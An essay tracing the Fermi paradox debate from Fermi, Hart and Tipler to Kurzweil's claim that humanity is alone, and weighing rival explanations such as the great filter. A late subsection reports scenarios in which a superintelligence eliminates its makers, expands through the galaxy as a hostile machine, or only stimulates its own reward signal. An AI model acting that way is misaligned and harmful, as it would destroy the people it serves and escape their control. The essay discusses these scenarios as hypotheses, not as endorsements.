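# Kurzweil's argument from the Fermi paradox that humanity is probably alone

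## The debate about the silent sky before Kurzweil, 1950 to 1983

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between high estimates of the number of alien civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil concluded from it that there are probably no other civilizations and that humanity is "in the lead". He argued that a civilization needs only a few centuries to go from its first machines to technology that fills its solar system and spreads at nearly the speed of light. If many civilizations existed, some would have reached that stage millions of years ago and would be impossible to miss.

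Physicists and astronomers worked out much of this reasoning between 1950 and 1983, before Kurzweil's book. Their dispute also bore on whether governments should fund the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which mostly means listening for radio signals.

### Fermi's question

In the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi, who had led the building of the first nuclear reactor, visited the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico and went to lunch with three colleagues, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. On the way they talked about flying saucers. Konopinski brought up a *New Yorker* cartoon in which little green men carried the city's missing trash cans into a saucer, and Fermi called this a very reasonable theory because it explained both the saucer reports and the missing cans. Later, at the table, he suddenly asked where everybody was. The others laughed because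 they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Jones reconstructed the scene in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985) from letters by the three surviving participants and dated it by the cartoon, which the magazine had printed on May 20, 1950.

The letters differ on how far Fermi took the question. York remembered Fermi calculating the probabilities of Earth-like planets, life, humans and lasting high technology, and concluding that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. Teller remembered little more than a remark that we may live "somewhere in the sticks", far from the galactic centre. York also vaguely recalled Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that technological civilizations might not last. None of the three recalled him saying that aliens do not exist. Robert Gray, in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor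 a Paradox* (2016), argues that Fermi doubted interstellar travel rather than the existence of aliens, and dates the first printed use of the phrase "Fermi paradox" to 1977. Gray's reading of Fermi fits the letters better than the legend does, but the letters were written 34 years after the lunch and cannot settle the question.

### Why the searchers expected company

York's list of probabilities resembles a formula that the radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in 1961, a year after he had run the first modern search for artificial radio signals. The Drake equation estimates N, the number of civilizations in our galaxy that we could detect by radio, as a product of seven factors:

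N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- R* is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- ne is the number of planets suitable for life around each star that has planets.
- fl is the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears.
- fi is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves.
- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that go on to build technology whose signals can cross interstellar space.
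- L is the number of years for which such a civilization keeps sending signals.

The first six factors multiplied together give the rate at which new signalling civilizations appear, and multiplying that rate by L gives the number signalling at any one time.

Astronomers can hope to measure the first factors in the formula. For life, intelligence and technology there is only one known case, and for L there is none, since our own signals have not stopped. The early searchers nevertheless chose generous values. Ten people, including Drake, discussed the equation at the first scientific meeting on SETI and estimated that the galaxy has between 1,000 and 100 million civilizations. Carl Sagan, the astronomer who became the search's best-known advocate, estimated about a million, and Drake about ten thousand. Sagan had taken up the subject in a 1963 paper partly because the astronomer Sebastian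 von Hoerner had reached a far lower estimate. A footnote in Sagan's paper was the first mention of Fermi's question in print.

This optimism rested on the idea that Earth is ordinary. The Harvard physicist Paul Horowitz, who built a portable receiver for the search, gave the reasons in The Planetary Report (1983). Most stars probably have planets. Organic molecules are common in interstellar matter, and the building blocks of life form readily when ultraviolet light and electric discharges pass through a flask of the gases in Earth's early atmosphere. He thought the galaxy, with its 200 billion stars, might be "teeming with life and technology".

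Horowitz also explained why sensible aliens would communicate by radio instead of visiting. Even with a perfect matter-antimatter engine, a rocket flight to another star would take as much energy as half a million years of US electricity use, while a radio telegram to a star 1,000 light-years away would cost about a dollar a word. Sagan (1982) made the same case to funders in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a petition published with 68 other signatories. It said that existing radio telescopes could detect a civilization no more advanced than ours across many thousands of light-years, for a few million dollars a year.

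But Horowitz also pointed out that humans had been capable of interstellar radio for only about 20 years, so any other civilization on the air was likely to be far more advanced. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev had proposed ranking civilizations by the power they use. A type II civilization uses the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10^26 watts for a star like the Sun. A type III civilization uses the output of a whole galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 watts, or a hundred billion Suns. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2015) puts humanity at about 0.7 on a later version of the scale with decimal steps. A type II or III civilization would be conspicuous even if it didn't try to communicate, because the energy it used would have to leave as heat. The physicist Freeman Dyson had already suggested looking for that heat in the infrared. The searchers were thus counting on civilizations that were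 very old and very capable, yet so inconspicuous that finding them would take a sensitive radio receiver.

### Time enough to cross the galaxy

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, the astronomer Michael Hart (1975) started from the observation, which he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He argued that if other civilizations had arisen in the galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and settled the galaxy as humans have settled the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. Hart knew that this inference needed more support, so he spent most of the paper arguing against other explanations of Fact A.

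Hart answered the objection that starflight is too hard by proposing that ships travel slowly. At a tenth of the speed of light, a trip to Sirius takes 88 years, which travellers could spend in suspended animation or which several generations could share aboard a large ship. The fuel requirement is also manageable. A ship of mass M at that speed has a kinetic energy of about 0.005Mc², where c is the speed of light, and fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007Fc². If only a third of the released energy goes into motion, F is 2.14M, so the ship and fuel together weigh 3.14 times as much as the ship alone. Because the ship must also brake at the far end, the factor of 3.14 applies twice, and it sets out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. Hart blamed the enormous fuel figures in earlier work on the assumption that starships must fly at close to the speed of light.

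Hart also argued that extraterrestrials would have had enough time to get here. He imagined humans sending expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and the resulting colonies later sending out their own. If the colonies didn't pause between voyages, the frontier would advance at a tenth of light speed and pass through most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If each pause lasted as long as a voyage, this would take roughly twice as long.

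Even a far slower frontier would have had time to cross the galaxy. At 1 percent of light speed, it would cover the galaxy's 100,000 light-years in 10 million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age of roughly 10 billion years. If nobody has arrived merely because everybody started late, the first starfaring species must have appeared after billions of years without one, and humans within a few million years of it. Hart called this a remarkable coincidence. Later astronomy has made it more remarkable. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, cites Charles Lineweaver's calculations that the median Earth-like planet in the galaxy is about 1.9 billion years older than the Earth, and compares that head start with crossing times of between one million and 100 million years.

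The remaining explanations appeal to alien behaviour, proposing that aliens prefer contemplation, blow themselves up, or keep the Earth as a wildlife preserve. Hart argued that such an explanation works only if it holds for every civilization at every time, a point central to much of the later debate. Contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of one planet of Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but not why their descendants stayed there in every later millennium, or why the peoples of Procyon, Sirius and Altair did the same.

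Hart concluded that we are probably the first civilization in the galaxy and that a long radio search would waste time and money. He allowed that one or two civilizations might have destroyed themselves and a few others might never have chosen to travel, but he found it implausible that 10,000 civilizations had all done one or the other.

### Probes instead of settlers

Hart's reliance on settlers was still a weak point, since someone has to pay for the ships and be willing to board them. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist then at Berkeley, replaced the settlers with self-replicating probes in his 1980 paper "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist". These probes are also called von Neumann machines, after the mathematician who showed that self-copying machines are possible in theory. A probe travels to another star and builds copies of itself using metal and hydrocarbons from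 asteroids and comets. The copies fly on to the next stars and do the same, while the original explores the system it has reached and reports home. It could also build a space habitat and use synthesized egg cells to grow members of the species that sent it.

Almost all of the expense is in the first launch. Tipler wrote that "one need only construct a few probes", enough for one of them to copy itself successfully somewhere else, in a passage reprinted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). He estimated the cost at about three billion dollars, a tenth of what the Apollo programme cost.

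Tipler worked out two timetables for probes to spread across the galaxy. In the fast one, probes travel at 5 percent of light speed, taking 100 years to fly between stars five light-years apart and another 100 years to copy themselves. The frontier therefore advances five light-years every two centuries and covers the galaxy in 4 million years. In the slow one, the probes use only the chemical rockets of 1980, which reach 0.03 percent of light speed, and take 300 million years, still only a few percent of the galaxy's age.

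The probes also weaken the explanation that civilizations destroy themselves, because once launched, they carry on whether or not their makers survive. Tipler argued that almost any motive for sending radio signals is a better motive for sending a probe, because a probe finds species that have no radio and returns information about every star it visits, even if nobody lives there. If a planet's inhabitants were slow to notice the probe, he wrote, it could build a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles long and put it in orbit around their planet.

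Tipler then used the absence of probes to set a limit on the Drake equation. He counted every star old enough to have produced a probe-building species as a failed trial. The galaxy has on the order of a hundred billion stars, so the product of the three factors for life, intelligence and technology can be no larger than about one in ten billion. This limit depends on the assumption that any species which reaches the radio stage soon launches probes. Tipler conceded that the evidence was not conclusive, since sufficiently advanced visitors could hide in the solar system. He listed Fermi among those who had already concluded that aliens do not exist, but the letters from Fermi's lunch companions do not support this.

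Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler's argument when he pushed to end NASA's funding for SETI in 1981. Supporters of the search, including Sagan's Planetary Society, had to persuade Congress to restore the funding.

### Sagan and Newman's reply

Sagan and the physicist William Newman answered Tipler in 1983, arguing among other points that self-replicating probes are too dangerous to build. After 125 doublings, a single ten-tonne probe would become a population of probes with the mass of some two hundred billion Suns. According to the summary of their calculation in *Cosmological thinking* (2010), unchecked copying could convert the whole galaxy into probes within 2 million years. They reasoned that any species clever enough to build such a machine would see this danger and refrain. A probe with a limit on its copying would be no safer in their view, because copying errors might remove the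 limit, as *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) explains.

Tipler had foreseen part of this. Engineers could build the controlling program so deeply into the copying program that a machine that lost one would lose the other. Colonies could hunt down strays. Or the makers might not mind, and might regard intelligent machines as their heirs. None of this guarantees safety, but the reply works only if the danger deters every species, and every faction within each species that is able to build one probe, for as long as it exists. Hart's objection to the contemplative Vegans was the same, and it also applies to another of Sagan and Newman's suggestions, that aliens deliberately bypassed the solar system because intelligence was evolving here. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, which extends Hart and Tipler's argument to the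 whole universe, Kipping (2026) credits the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues (2014) with the current name for this mistake, the "monocultural fallacy". Ćirković gives a more general rule, that an explanation that needs many separate local causes, all with the same result, is weaker than one that needs a few.

Sagan and Newman also proposed that some civilizations build machines to prey on the probes. This explanation does not require every civilization to behave alike, but it does not seem to work. Predators no faster than the probes would have trouble catching them, because the probes are always moving outward, and Kipping cites simulations by Duncan Forgan in which predators have little effect on the number of probes.

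Newman and Sagan's argument about the speed of expansion is stronger. Hart and Tipler had assumed that the frontier advances at a steady rate. According to Drake (1985), Newman and Sagan had earlier modelled settlement as more like the diffusion of a gas. Such a spread is much slower and can leave regions untouched, and it does not require every civilization to make the same choice. But the model suits biological settlers better than machines, which have less reason to be selective about where they stop or to wait for a population to grow.

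The requirement that a solution hold for every civilization is very hard to meet if there are a million civilizations, as Sagan supposed. It is much easier to meet if there are only three, since they could all stay at home by chance. Hart and Tipler therefore had a strong case that the galaxy is not crowded, but a weaker one that it is empty. Ellery, in *Self replicating probes in SETI*, finds no clear winner in the exchange of the early 1980s, in which Sagan relied on the Copernican principle that we are nothing special and Tipler on Occam's razor, the preference for the explanation that assumes least.

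Tipler's timetable also supposed that a species needs about a century to get from interstellar radio to a self-replicating probe with human-level intelligence, a figure he took from computer experts' forecasts for our own species. He considered the case in which every civilization dies or loses interest before it reaches the probe stage. With Sagan's optimistic value of one new communicating civilization every ten years, each lasting at most 100 years, the galaxy would hold about ten at a time. But if the step to probes took a million years, the same multiplication would allow 100,000, close to the crowded galaxy Sagan had proposed. Tipler had expert opinion to support his century, but no general account of why technology should advance that fast, on Earth or elsewhere, or why it should go on to the scale of stars. Kurzweil offered one with his law of accelerating returns, the thesis that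 evolution and technology, above all information technology, improve exponentially.

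## Kurzweil's argument step by step, 2002 to 2022

Until about 2000, Kurzweil expected, as SETI researchers did, that there was intelligent life elsewhere. He explained his change of mind in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), an essay with a section called "Why SETI Will Fail". He repeated the argument in *The Intelligent Universe* (2002), a talk that the website Edge published, and made it at greatest length in chapter 6 of *The Singularity Is Near*. In 2008 he gave it as his answer when Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about. The versions differ mainly in their numbers and in how confident he sounds.

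### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil came to the law through his work as an inventor. As he recalls in *The Power of Ideas*, the prologue of the 2005 book, he realized in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and he began to model how fast computers and communications were improving. He came to think that every evolutionary process speeds up because each stage uses the products of earlier ones. In the 2002 talk he traced this from biology to machines. DNA took billions of years to evolve, animal body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. Stone tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, while the printing press spread in about a century. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, and now use computers to design new ones.

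The 2001 essay adds two mechanisms. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money into it, so the growth rate itself grows. When one method reaches its limits, another takes over. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers by their speed per thousand dollars and found that the trend continued through five successive methods, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. The speed that a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He estimated that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade. At that rate, the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

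Kurzweil uses the term "Singularity" for a coming period in which machine intelligence grows so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. He dates it to around 2045 and expects people to merge with their machines. His argument about aliens depends on what happens afterwards. In 2008 he estimated that the world's computers could perform 10^17 calculations per second in 2000, and that all human brains together could perform 10^26. He expected computers to reach 10^69 by 2100, which according to his 2005 book would take about 0.05 percent of the solar system's matter.

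That is an increase of 52 powers of ten in a century, after 19 in the century before. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account, describes the law as an exponential trend that Kurzweil treats as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. His own figures allow a partial check. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is a doubling roughly every 16 months, whereas a doubling every year would have multiplied it by more than 250,000. So growth stayed exponential, but its rate stopped rising. If total computing power grew at this slower pace, it would take well over two centuries to reach 10^69.

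### From the law to an empty sky

The argument has six premises:

1. Civilizations are common. Kurzweil calls this the SETI assumption, and takes it to mean thousands or millions of civilizations in our galaxy and billions in the universe.
2. Their ages differ by millions of years or more, because biological evolution is so slow. Hardly any of the civilizations ahead of us would be ahead by only a few decades.
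3. A civilization with our level of radio needs one century, or two at most, to reach type II and command the whole output of its star.
4. It then expands at nearly the speed of light by means of tiny self-replicating machines.
5. All this activity produces an enormous number of noticeable signals.
6. We have noticed none.

Kurzweil keeps the other five and drops the SETI assumption.

The argument leaves room for a large error in the estimate of a century or two. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, and a type II civilization uses about 20 trillion times as much. To reach that level in two centuries, our energy use would have to grow by about 17 percent a year. At 2 percent a year it would take about 1,500 years, but a civilization a million years ahead of us would still have reached type II long ago. The argument would be weakened far more if growth stops early. Kurzweil's evidence that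 it doesn't stop comes only from Earth, which is itself far from type II.

Kurzweil expects civilizations to expand because computing power grows in two ways. Engineers pack more of it into each chip, and factories make more chips, about 8 percent more each year when he wrote the book. Once engineers can pack in no more and the solar system has no spare matter for new chips, expanding beyond it is the main way left to add computing power. He allows that engineers might build computers at subatomic scales, but thinks this so difficult that civilizations would still be under pressure to expand. Under John Smart's transcension hypothesis, which the book mentions, civilizations turn inward instead.

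The travellers would be self-replicating nanobots, measured in microns and therefore much smaller than Tipler's probes. A civilization would send out many trillions of them. Those that reached another planetary system would multiply there, and the colony could then receive more software at the speed of light and catch later nanobots that would otherwise fly past. Kurzweil doesn't explain how the first arrivals would brake. This gap hardly matters inside our galaxy, since Hart's and Tipler's much slower ships would have had time to cross it, but it does matter for other galaxies. Machines from a galaxy 100 million light-years away would take ten billion years to get here at 1 percent of light speed, but little more than 100 million years at nearly light speed.

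Kurzweil used the claim about noticeable signals to answer a common defence of SETI, that astronomers are looking for a needle in a haystack and have barely started. He accepted in the book that they had examined only very thin slices of a search space with nine dimensions, including distance, frequency and polarization. But he argued that a single advanced civilization would emit billions or trillions of needles, mostly as by-products of its computing and communication. By 2008 he had raised the number to "trillions of trillions of needles".

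The book also contains evidence against this. Kurzweil notes that long-distance communication on Earth was moving from radio to cable and optical fibre, so the amount of electromagnetic information leaving the planet had stayed fairly steady for a decade, even though total communication had grown enormously. If our own progress has not increased the signals we leak into space, progress elsewhere may not either. A civilization would find it harder to conceal its waste heat than its signals. When Kurzweil returned to the subject in *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he relied less on stray signals. He said that civilizations millions of years ahead of us "would be doing galaxy-wide engineering", and that we see nothing of the kind.

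The shift also helps him with the last premise. An essay on Caltech's alumni website calls it a sweeping judgement to conclude from such restricted data that we are alone. This objection is fair for radio signals. According to the 2001 essay, the astronomer Seth Shostak told Kurzweil's research assistant that the most sensitive search then under way had covered only 500 star systems. The objection is much weaker against the absence of rebuilt galaxies, because finding them would not take a sensitive receiver.

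### Two results from the Drake equation

In the book, Kurzweil used the Drake equation to test the SETI assumption. He replaced the rate of star formation with the number of stars in the galaxy, and the lifetime of a civilization with the fraction of the universe's age that it spends broadcasting. He calculated the result with both generous and cautious values.

| Factor | Generous | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
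| Stars in the galaxy | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Habitable planets per star with planets | 2 | 0.1 |
| Fraction of these on which life appears | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Fraction of living planets with intelligence | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Fraction of intelligent species with radio | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fraction of the universe's age spent broadcasting | 10^-4 (a million years) | 10^-6 (ten thousand years) |
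| **Civilizations broadcasting now** | **1,250,000** | **1.25** |

The cautious values are lower by a factor of 20 for habitable planets, 50 for life, 10 for intelligence and 100 for broadcasting time, a combined factor of a million. Kurzweil responded to the lower result by remarking that we already know of one civilization. He thought the equation mostly shows how uncertain the estimates are, and he conceded that the silence is a paradox only for those who accept the optimistic values. In the 2022 interview he still called both sets of assumptions very reasonable, though he remembered the higher result as thousands of civilizations per galaxy.

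Kurzweil seems to have conceded too much. The Drake equation counts civilizations that are broadcasting at the same time. But if civilizations start to expand within a few centuries and never disappear, what matters is how many have ever arisen, and the factor for broadcasting time drops out. The cautious values then give 1.25 million civilizations over the history of the galaxy. Each had ten thousand years to start expanding, which Kurzweil thinks takes two hundred. So if he is right about technology, the silence is puzzling even with the cautious values. For humanity to be the galaxy's only civilization ever, the chances of life and intelligence would have to be about a million times lower still, close to the limit Tipler derived in 1980.

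### Could they all be silent?

Kurzweil grants that any one civilization might have destroyed itself, or might be leaving us alone as the explorers in *Star Trek* do with primitive species. But he doesn't find it credible that billions of civilizations have all done one or the other. Hart made the same objection about a smaller number of civilizations. Kurzweil replies similarly to the suggestion that advanced civilizations give up radio. He expects them to find better methods, but doubts that millions of civilizations would all have no use for electromagnetic waves and not even produce them as a by-product.

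The strength of this reply depends heavily on the number of civilizations. Suppose that each one stays hidden with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all of them stay hidden is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, for ten civilizations, and about 10^-46 for a thousand. For a billion civilizations to have an even chance of all staying hidden, each would need to have less than one chance in a billion of being detected. The calculation does not apply if a single cause silences all of them.

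The number of civilizations we could have detected is also smaller than Kurzweil's billions, because nearly all of those are in other galaxies. At such distances, only type III civilizations would stand out. A type II civilization uses only about a hundred-billionth of its galaxy's energy output and could easily go unnoticed. For type II, the relevant count is closer to the thousands or millions that the SETI assumption allows for our own galaxy, which is still enough to make it very improbable that all of them would be silent.

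The silence is much weaker evidence against a few other civilizations than against many. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the galaxy contains no others or exactly three, and who gives each a 90 percent chance of staying hidden, should raise the probability of "none" only from 50 to about 58 percent after finding a quiet sky. Kurzweil would reject the 90 percent figure because he believes advanced civilizations are conspicuous. If each had only a 1 percent chance of going unnoticed, all three would do so only once in a million cases. The step from "not many" to "none" therefore depends on his claims about growth, expansion and visibility, and the appeal to large numbers does little to support it.

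Kurzweil's replies about distance and hiding are less successful. He says that SETI will not find civilizations outside our light sphere, the region from which signals could have reached us by now. He adds that civilizations inside it that want to stay hidden would be intelligent enough to succeed. Both replies support his prediction that SETI will fail, but neither gives a reason to think that the civilizations don't exist. His only other answer to hiding is to repeat that civilizations would not all make the same choice.

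### Alone, first or most advanced

In 2001, 2002 and 2005, Kurzweil gave nearly the same answer to the objection that it seems an extraordinary coincidence for one planet among billions of trillions to be in the lead. He compared this to the laws of physics, which also seem improbably well suited to life, but in a universe without life nobody would be there to notice. He argued that a similar "anthropic principle" applies to our being in the lead, because if we weren't here, we wouldn't be noticing it.

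Kurzweil was appealing to an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain observers. Such an effect can explain why we find ourselves on a habitable planet. It does not by itself explain why we are ahead of everyone else, since the second or the millionth species to arise could also wonder about its rank. Kurzweil also needs the premise that latecomers never get the chance to do so. His account of expansion supports this premise, because an earlier civilization that used all the matter it reached would have turned our solar system into "someone else's computer" before humans could evolve. Every species able to wonder about its rank would then find nobody ahead of it nearby. But if all observers find their surroundings empty, then empty surroundings are poor evidence about how many civilizations exist farther away. Researchers have since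 used models of expansion to try to calculate how much this weakens the argument.

None of the eight chapters of *The Singularity Is Nearer* is devoted to alien life, but Kurzweil returns in the book to the life-friendly laws of physics and quotes an objection from the astronomer Martin Rees. In the passage, which Goodreads reproduces in *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*, a firing squad shoots at a prisoner and every shot misses. The prisoner can wonder about this only because the shots missed, but the misses still need explaining. The same objection applies to our being in the lead.

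Part of the puzzle comes from the way Kurzweil runs three claims together:

- Humanity is alone if no other technological civilization exists.
- Humanity is first if no other arose earlier.
- Humanity is the most advanced if no other is ahead of us now.

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil concluded that there are probably no other civilizations, and added, "In other words, we are in the lead." But we could be first without being alone if others came later, and we could be the most advanced without being first if earlier civilizations died out. Our lead would be a coincidence only if there were other civilizations. If the order of arrival is random, our chance of being first is one in a million among a million civilizations, but one in four among four. If no other civilization has ever arisen, we would instead need to explain why there has been only one, and low enough values in the Drake equation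 would explain that.

A quiet sky suggests that no civilization whose light has reached us is far ahead of us. But it is compatible with civilizations at our own level, whose signals would be faint, and with one a billion light-years away that began to expand half a billion years ago, because the light from its expansion hasn't reached us yet. Kurzweil's later statements are closer to this limited conclusion than his flat claim in 2008 that other civilizations "don't exist". In Business Insider's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil, here's the one scientific fact that blows my mind* (2016), he said that we "may be in the lead", and that Earth may be the only place with a technological civilization "at least within our light sphere". When Fridman asked him in 2022 whether there are intelligent aliens, he answered, "My hunch is no."

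## Other explanations of the silence, 1998 to 2026

Kurzweil resolves the paradox by giving up the claim that civilizations are common. Other writers keep that claim or leave it open, and instead give up one of his claims about growth, expansion or visibility. Their explanations must still hold for every civilization at every time, as Hart demanded. Some do this better than Kurzweil allowed, because they propose a single cause that acts on all civilizations.

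### The great filter

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, did not commit himself to one false premise. He listed the steps by which lifeless matter could lead to a civilization that visibly fills the universe:

1. A suitable star system, including organic molecules
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
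6. Multi-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Humanity's present stage
9. An explosion of colonization

As far as we can tell, none of the billion trillion stars whose past we can see has produced the last step. If every step were fairly likely, many would have. So at least one step must be very improbable, and the great filter is whatever makes that step improbable.

The silence limits only the combined probability of all the steps. Let p be the chance that a star gives rise to a civilization like ours, and q the chance that such a civilization expands visibly. Among 10^20 stars, the expected number of expanding civilizations is 10^20 × p × q, which can't be much more than one. If p is 10^-20 and q is close to one, we are probably alone and likely to expand. If p and q are both 10^-10, ten billion civilizations have reached our stage and almost all of them failed to expand.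 The sky looks the same in both cases, because we could not detect a civilization like ours in another galaxy.

Kurzweil expects humanity to expand, so he in effect sets q near one and puts the filter behind us. But the silence alone is no more evidence for a filter behind us than for one ahead. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, calculated that if even a tenth of the filter lies ahead, measured in powers of ten, our chance of starting a wave of colonization is below 1 percent. If the whole filter is 20 powers of ten, a tenth of it is two, or a factor of 100.

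Hanson showed that the time each step took on Earth can be a misleading guide to its difficulty, and so to where the filter lies. Suppose that a burglar has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and that the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. He will almost always fail. In the rare cases where he succeeds, the last three locks take on average 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, although the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. Life on Earth also had limited time, and observers could exist only on a planet where every step succeeded. The few hundred million years that life took to appear here therefore don't show that its origin was easy.

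Hanson counted roughly nine hard biological steps and added two more, getting the right planet and surviving the near future. If each step cut the odds by a factor of 100 on average, all of them together would cut the odds by a factor of 10^22, enough to account for the silence. He thought the biological steps were the most likely to make up the bulk of the filter, which agrees with Kurzweil's position. But nobody has measured how improbable the steps are, so this shows only that the filter could be behind us.

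### Why life on Mars would be bad news

In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that space probes would find Mars sterile. If life had arisen independently on two planets of the same star, its origin could hardly be improbable, and it must have happened millions of times across the galaxy. The filter would then have to be a later step, perhaps one still ahead of us. Fossils of a complex animal would be worse news than bacteria, because they would rule out more of the steps behind us as the filter.

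Even if bacteria were found on Mars, Bostrom would still have other candidates for the improbable step. He looked for steps that evolution took only once and that took a long time even after their preconditions were in place. This ruled out flight and sight, which both evolved several times, but not the change from simple to complex cells, which took about 1.8 billion years and, as far as we know, happened once. The discovery would also mean much less if meteorites had carried life between Mars and Earth, a possibility Hanson had raised.

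On Bostrom's argument, evidence that life and intelligence arise easily would count against two of Kurzweil's beliefs, that we are probably alone and that we have a great future. Katja Grace, in *SIA says AI is no big threat*, gives a reason to worry even without such evidence. The self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule for reasoning about one's own existence, gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers are in our situation. In the example above, a filter split evenly between past and future gives ten billion civilizations at our stage instead of about one, so SIA favours it by a factor of ten billion. Grace notes that under a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, the answer depends on who counts as an observer. Anyone who accepts SIA has a strong reason to reject Kurzweil's placement of the filter, but the choice between the rules remains open.

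### Shared causes

Kurzweil treats the fates of civilizations as independent when he objects that billions of them could not all have destroyed themselves. Bostrom described a possible common cause of destruction, a technology that practically every advanced civilization discovers and that destroys practically every civilization that discovers it. A physics experiment with an unforeseen result would be an example, since the laws of physics are the same everywhere.

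Total silence is less improbable if all civilizations face the same hazard. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a technology exists which no civilization survives, the chance of silence is at least one in ten, whether there are a thousand civilizations or a billion.

To explain the silence, however, the hazard must destroy almost every civilization. If a million civilizations arose in the galaxy and one in a thousand escaped, a thousand would be free to expand. Bostrom therefore dismissed asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes as explanations, because some civilizations would survive them by luck. He also dismissed collapses from which a civilization recovers, because a species on a planet billions of years older than Earth could have failed a thousand times and still arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago.

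A single power could also impose silence on everyone else. Hanson considered a civilization that spread first and then forced all latecomers to leave nature undisturbed. This needs no agreement among civilizations, but the first one would have to travel faster than light to control the whole visible universe. Otherwise, different regions should have different rulers and look different. Our galaxy looks much like its neighbours, so it is hard to regard it as a nature reserve surrounded by rebuilt galaxies.

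### Artificial intelligence as the filter

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI is a hazard civilizations share, and that they do not usually survive long enough to use the power of a star. He expects AI to advance faster than space travel everywhere, because software can improve without the energy and material limits that slow spacecraft. A civilization would therefore meet its most dangerous technology while it still lives on one planet. Rival states might give AI control of weapons and start a nuclear war by accident, or a superintelligence might eliminate its makers, for instance with an engineered virus.

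Garrett concludes that a civilization typically sends radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. He multiplies the first six factors of the Drake equation, using optimistic values, and gets one new civilization every century. Only one or two would then be transmitting at any time, which fits the failure of radio searches to find any.

The absence of expansion is much harder to explain this way. At the same rate, the galaxy would have produced 100 million civilizations in ten billion years, and AI would have had to stop every one of them from launching anything that could spread. Garrett himself writes that machine civilizations would be especially well adapted to space and could spread through the galaxy.

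Grace had objected more than a decade earlier that an AI which takes control of its planet and goes on to use the resources of the universe has passed the entire filter, so it cannot be what stops civilizations from passing. Gregory Lewis, in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, developed the point from a remark by Hanson that a hostile superintelligence "should be visible". Lewis inferred that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less likely they should think it that hostile, expanding AI is the main danger. James Miller, in *When two existential risks are better than one* (2019), built Bayesian models of these two dangers, a future filter and hostile AI. In some of them, strong evidence for both dangers justifies more optimism than equally strong evidence for only one, because at most one can be real. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi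 Question?* (2024) raised the same objection to Garrett's paper, noting that searches should also detect the activities of a machine culture.

The objection does not apply to Garrett's nuclear war, which would destroy the machines along with their makers. It also does not apply to an AI with no use for distant resources, such as one that only stimulates its own reward signal. Readers raised this exception in the comments on Lewis's essay. But both cases would have to account for all 100 million civilizations, since a single machine that expanded would be enough to fill the galaxy. Kurzweil's argument also does not depend on whether the makers survive, because machines that replaced them would count as advanced civilizations in his sense.

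Another commenter on Lewis's essay pointed out that very fast expansion would be hard to see coming. At 99.9 percent of light speed, machines from the far side of the galaxy would arrive only about 100 years after the light from their departure. This is a problem for Kurzweil, who expects civilizations to expand at nearly light speed and to be impossible to miss. But machines that set out from within the galaxy millions of years ago would already be here.

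### Limits to growth

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that consumption cannot grow exponentially forever, because the Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate. Human populations that grew fast have often stopped growing or collapsed, as on Easter Island, while others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have grown slowly. If the same constraint applies everywhere, extraterrestrial civilizations either slow down or collapse, and both kinds could exist without us noticing them.

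Finite resources explain the silence better than a universal change of mind, because every civilization faces them. They would certainly interfere with Kurzweil's timetable for computing power. But he also argues that civilizations expand because they run short of resources at home, and Haqq-Misra and Baum acknowledge that shortage often drives migration on Earth.

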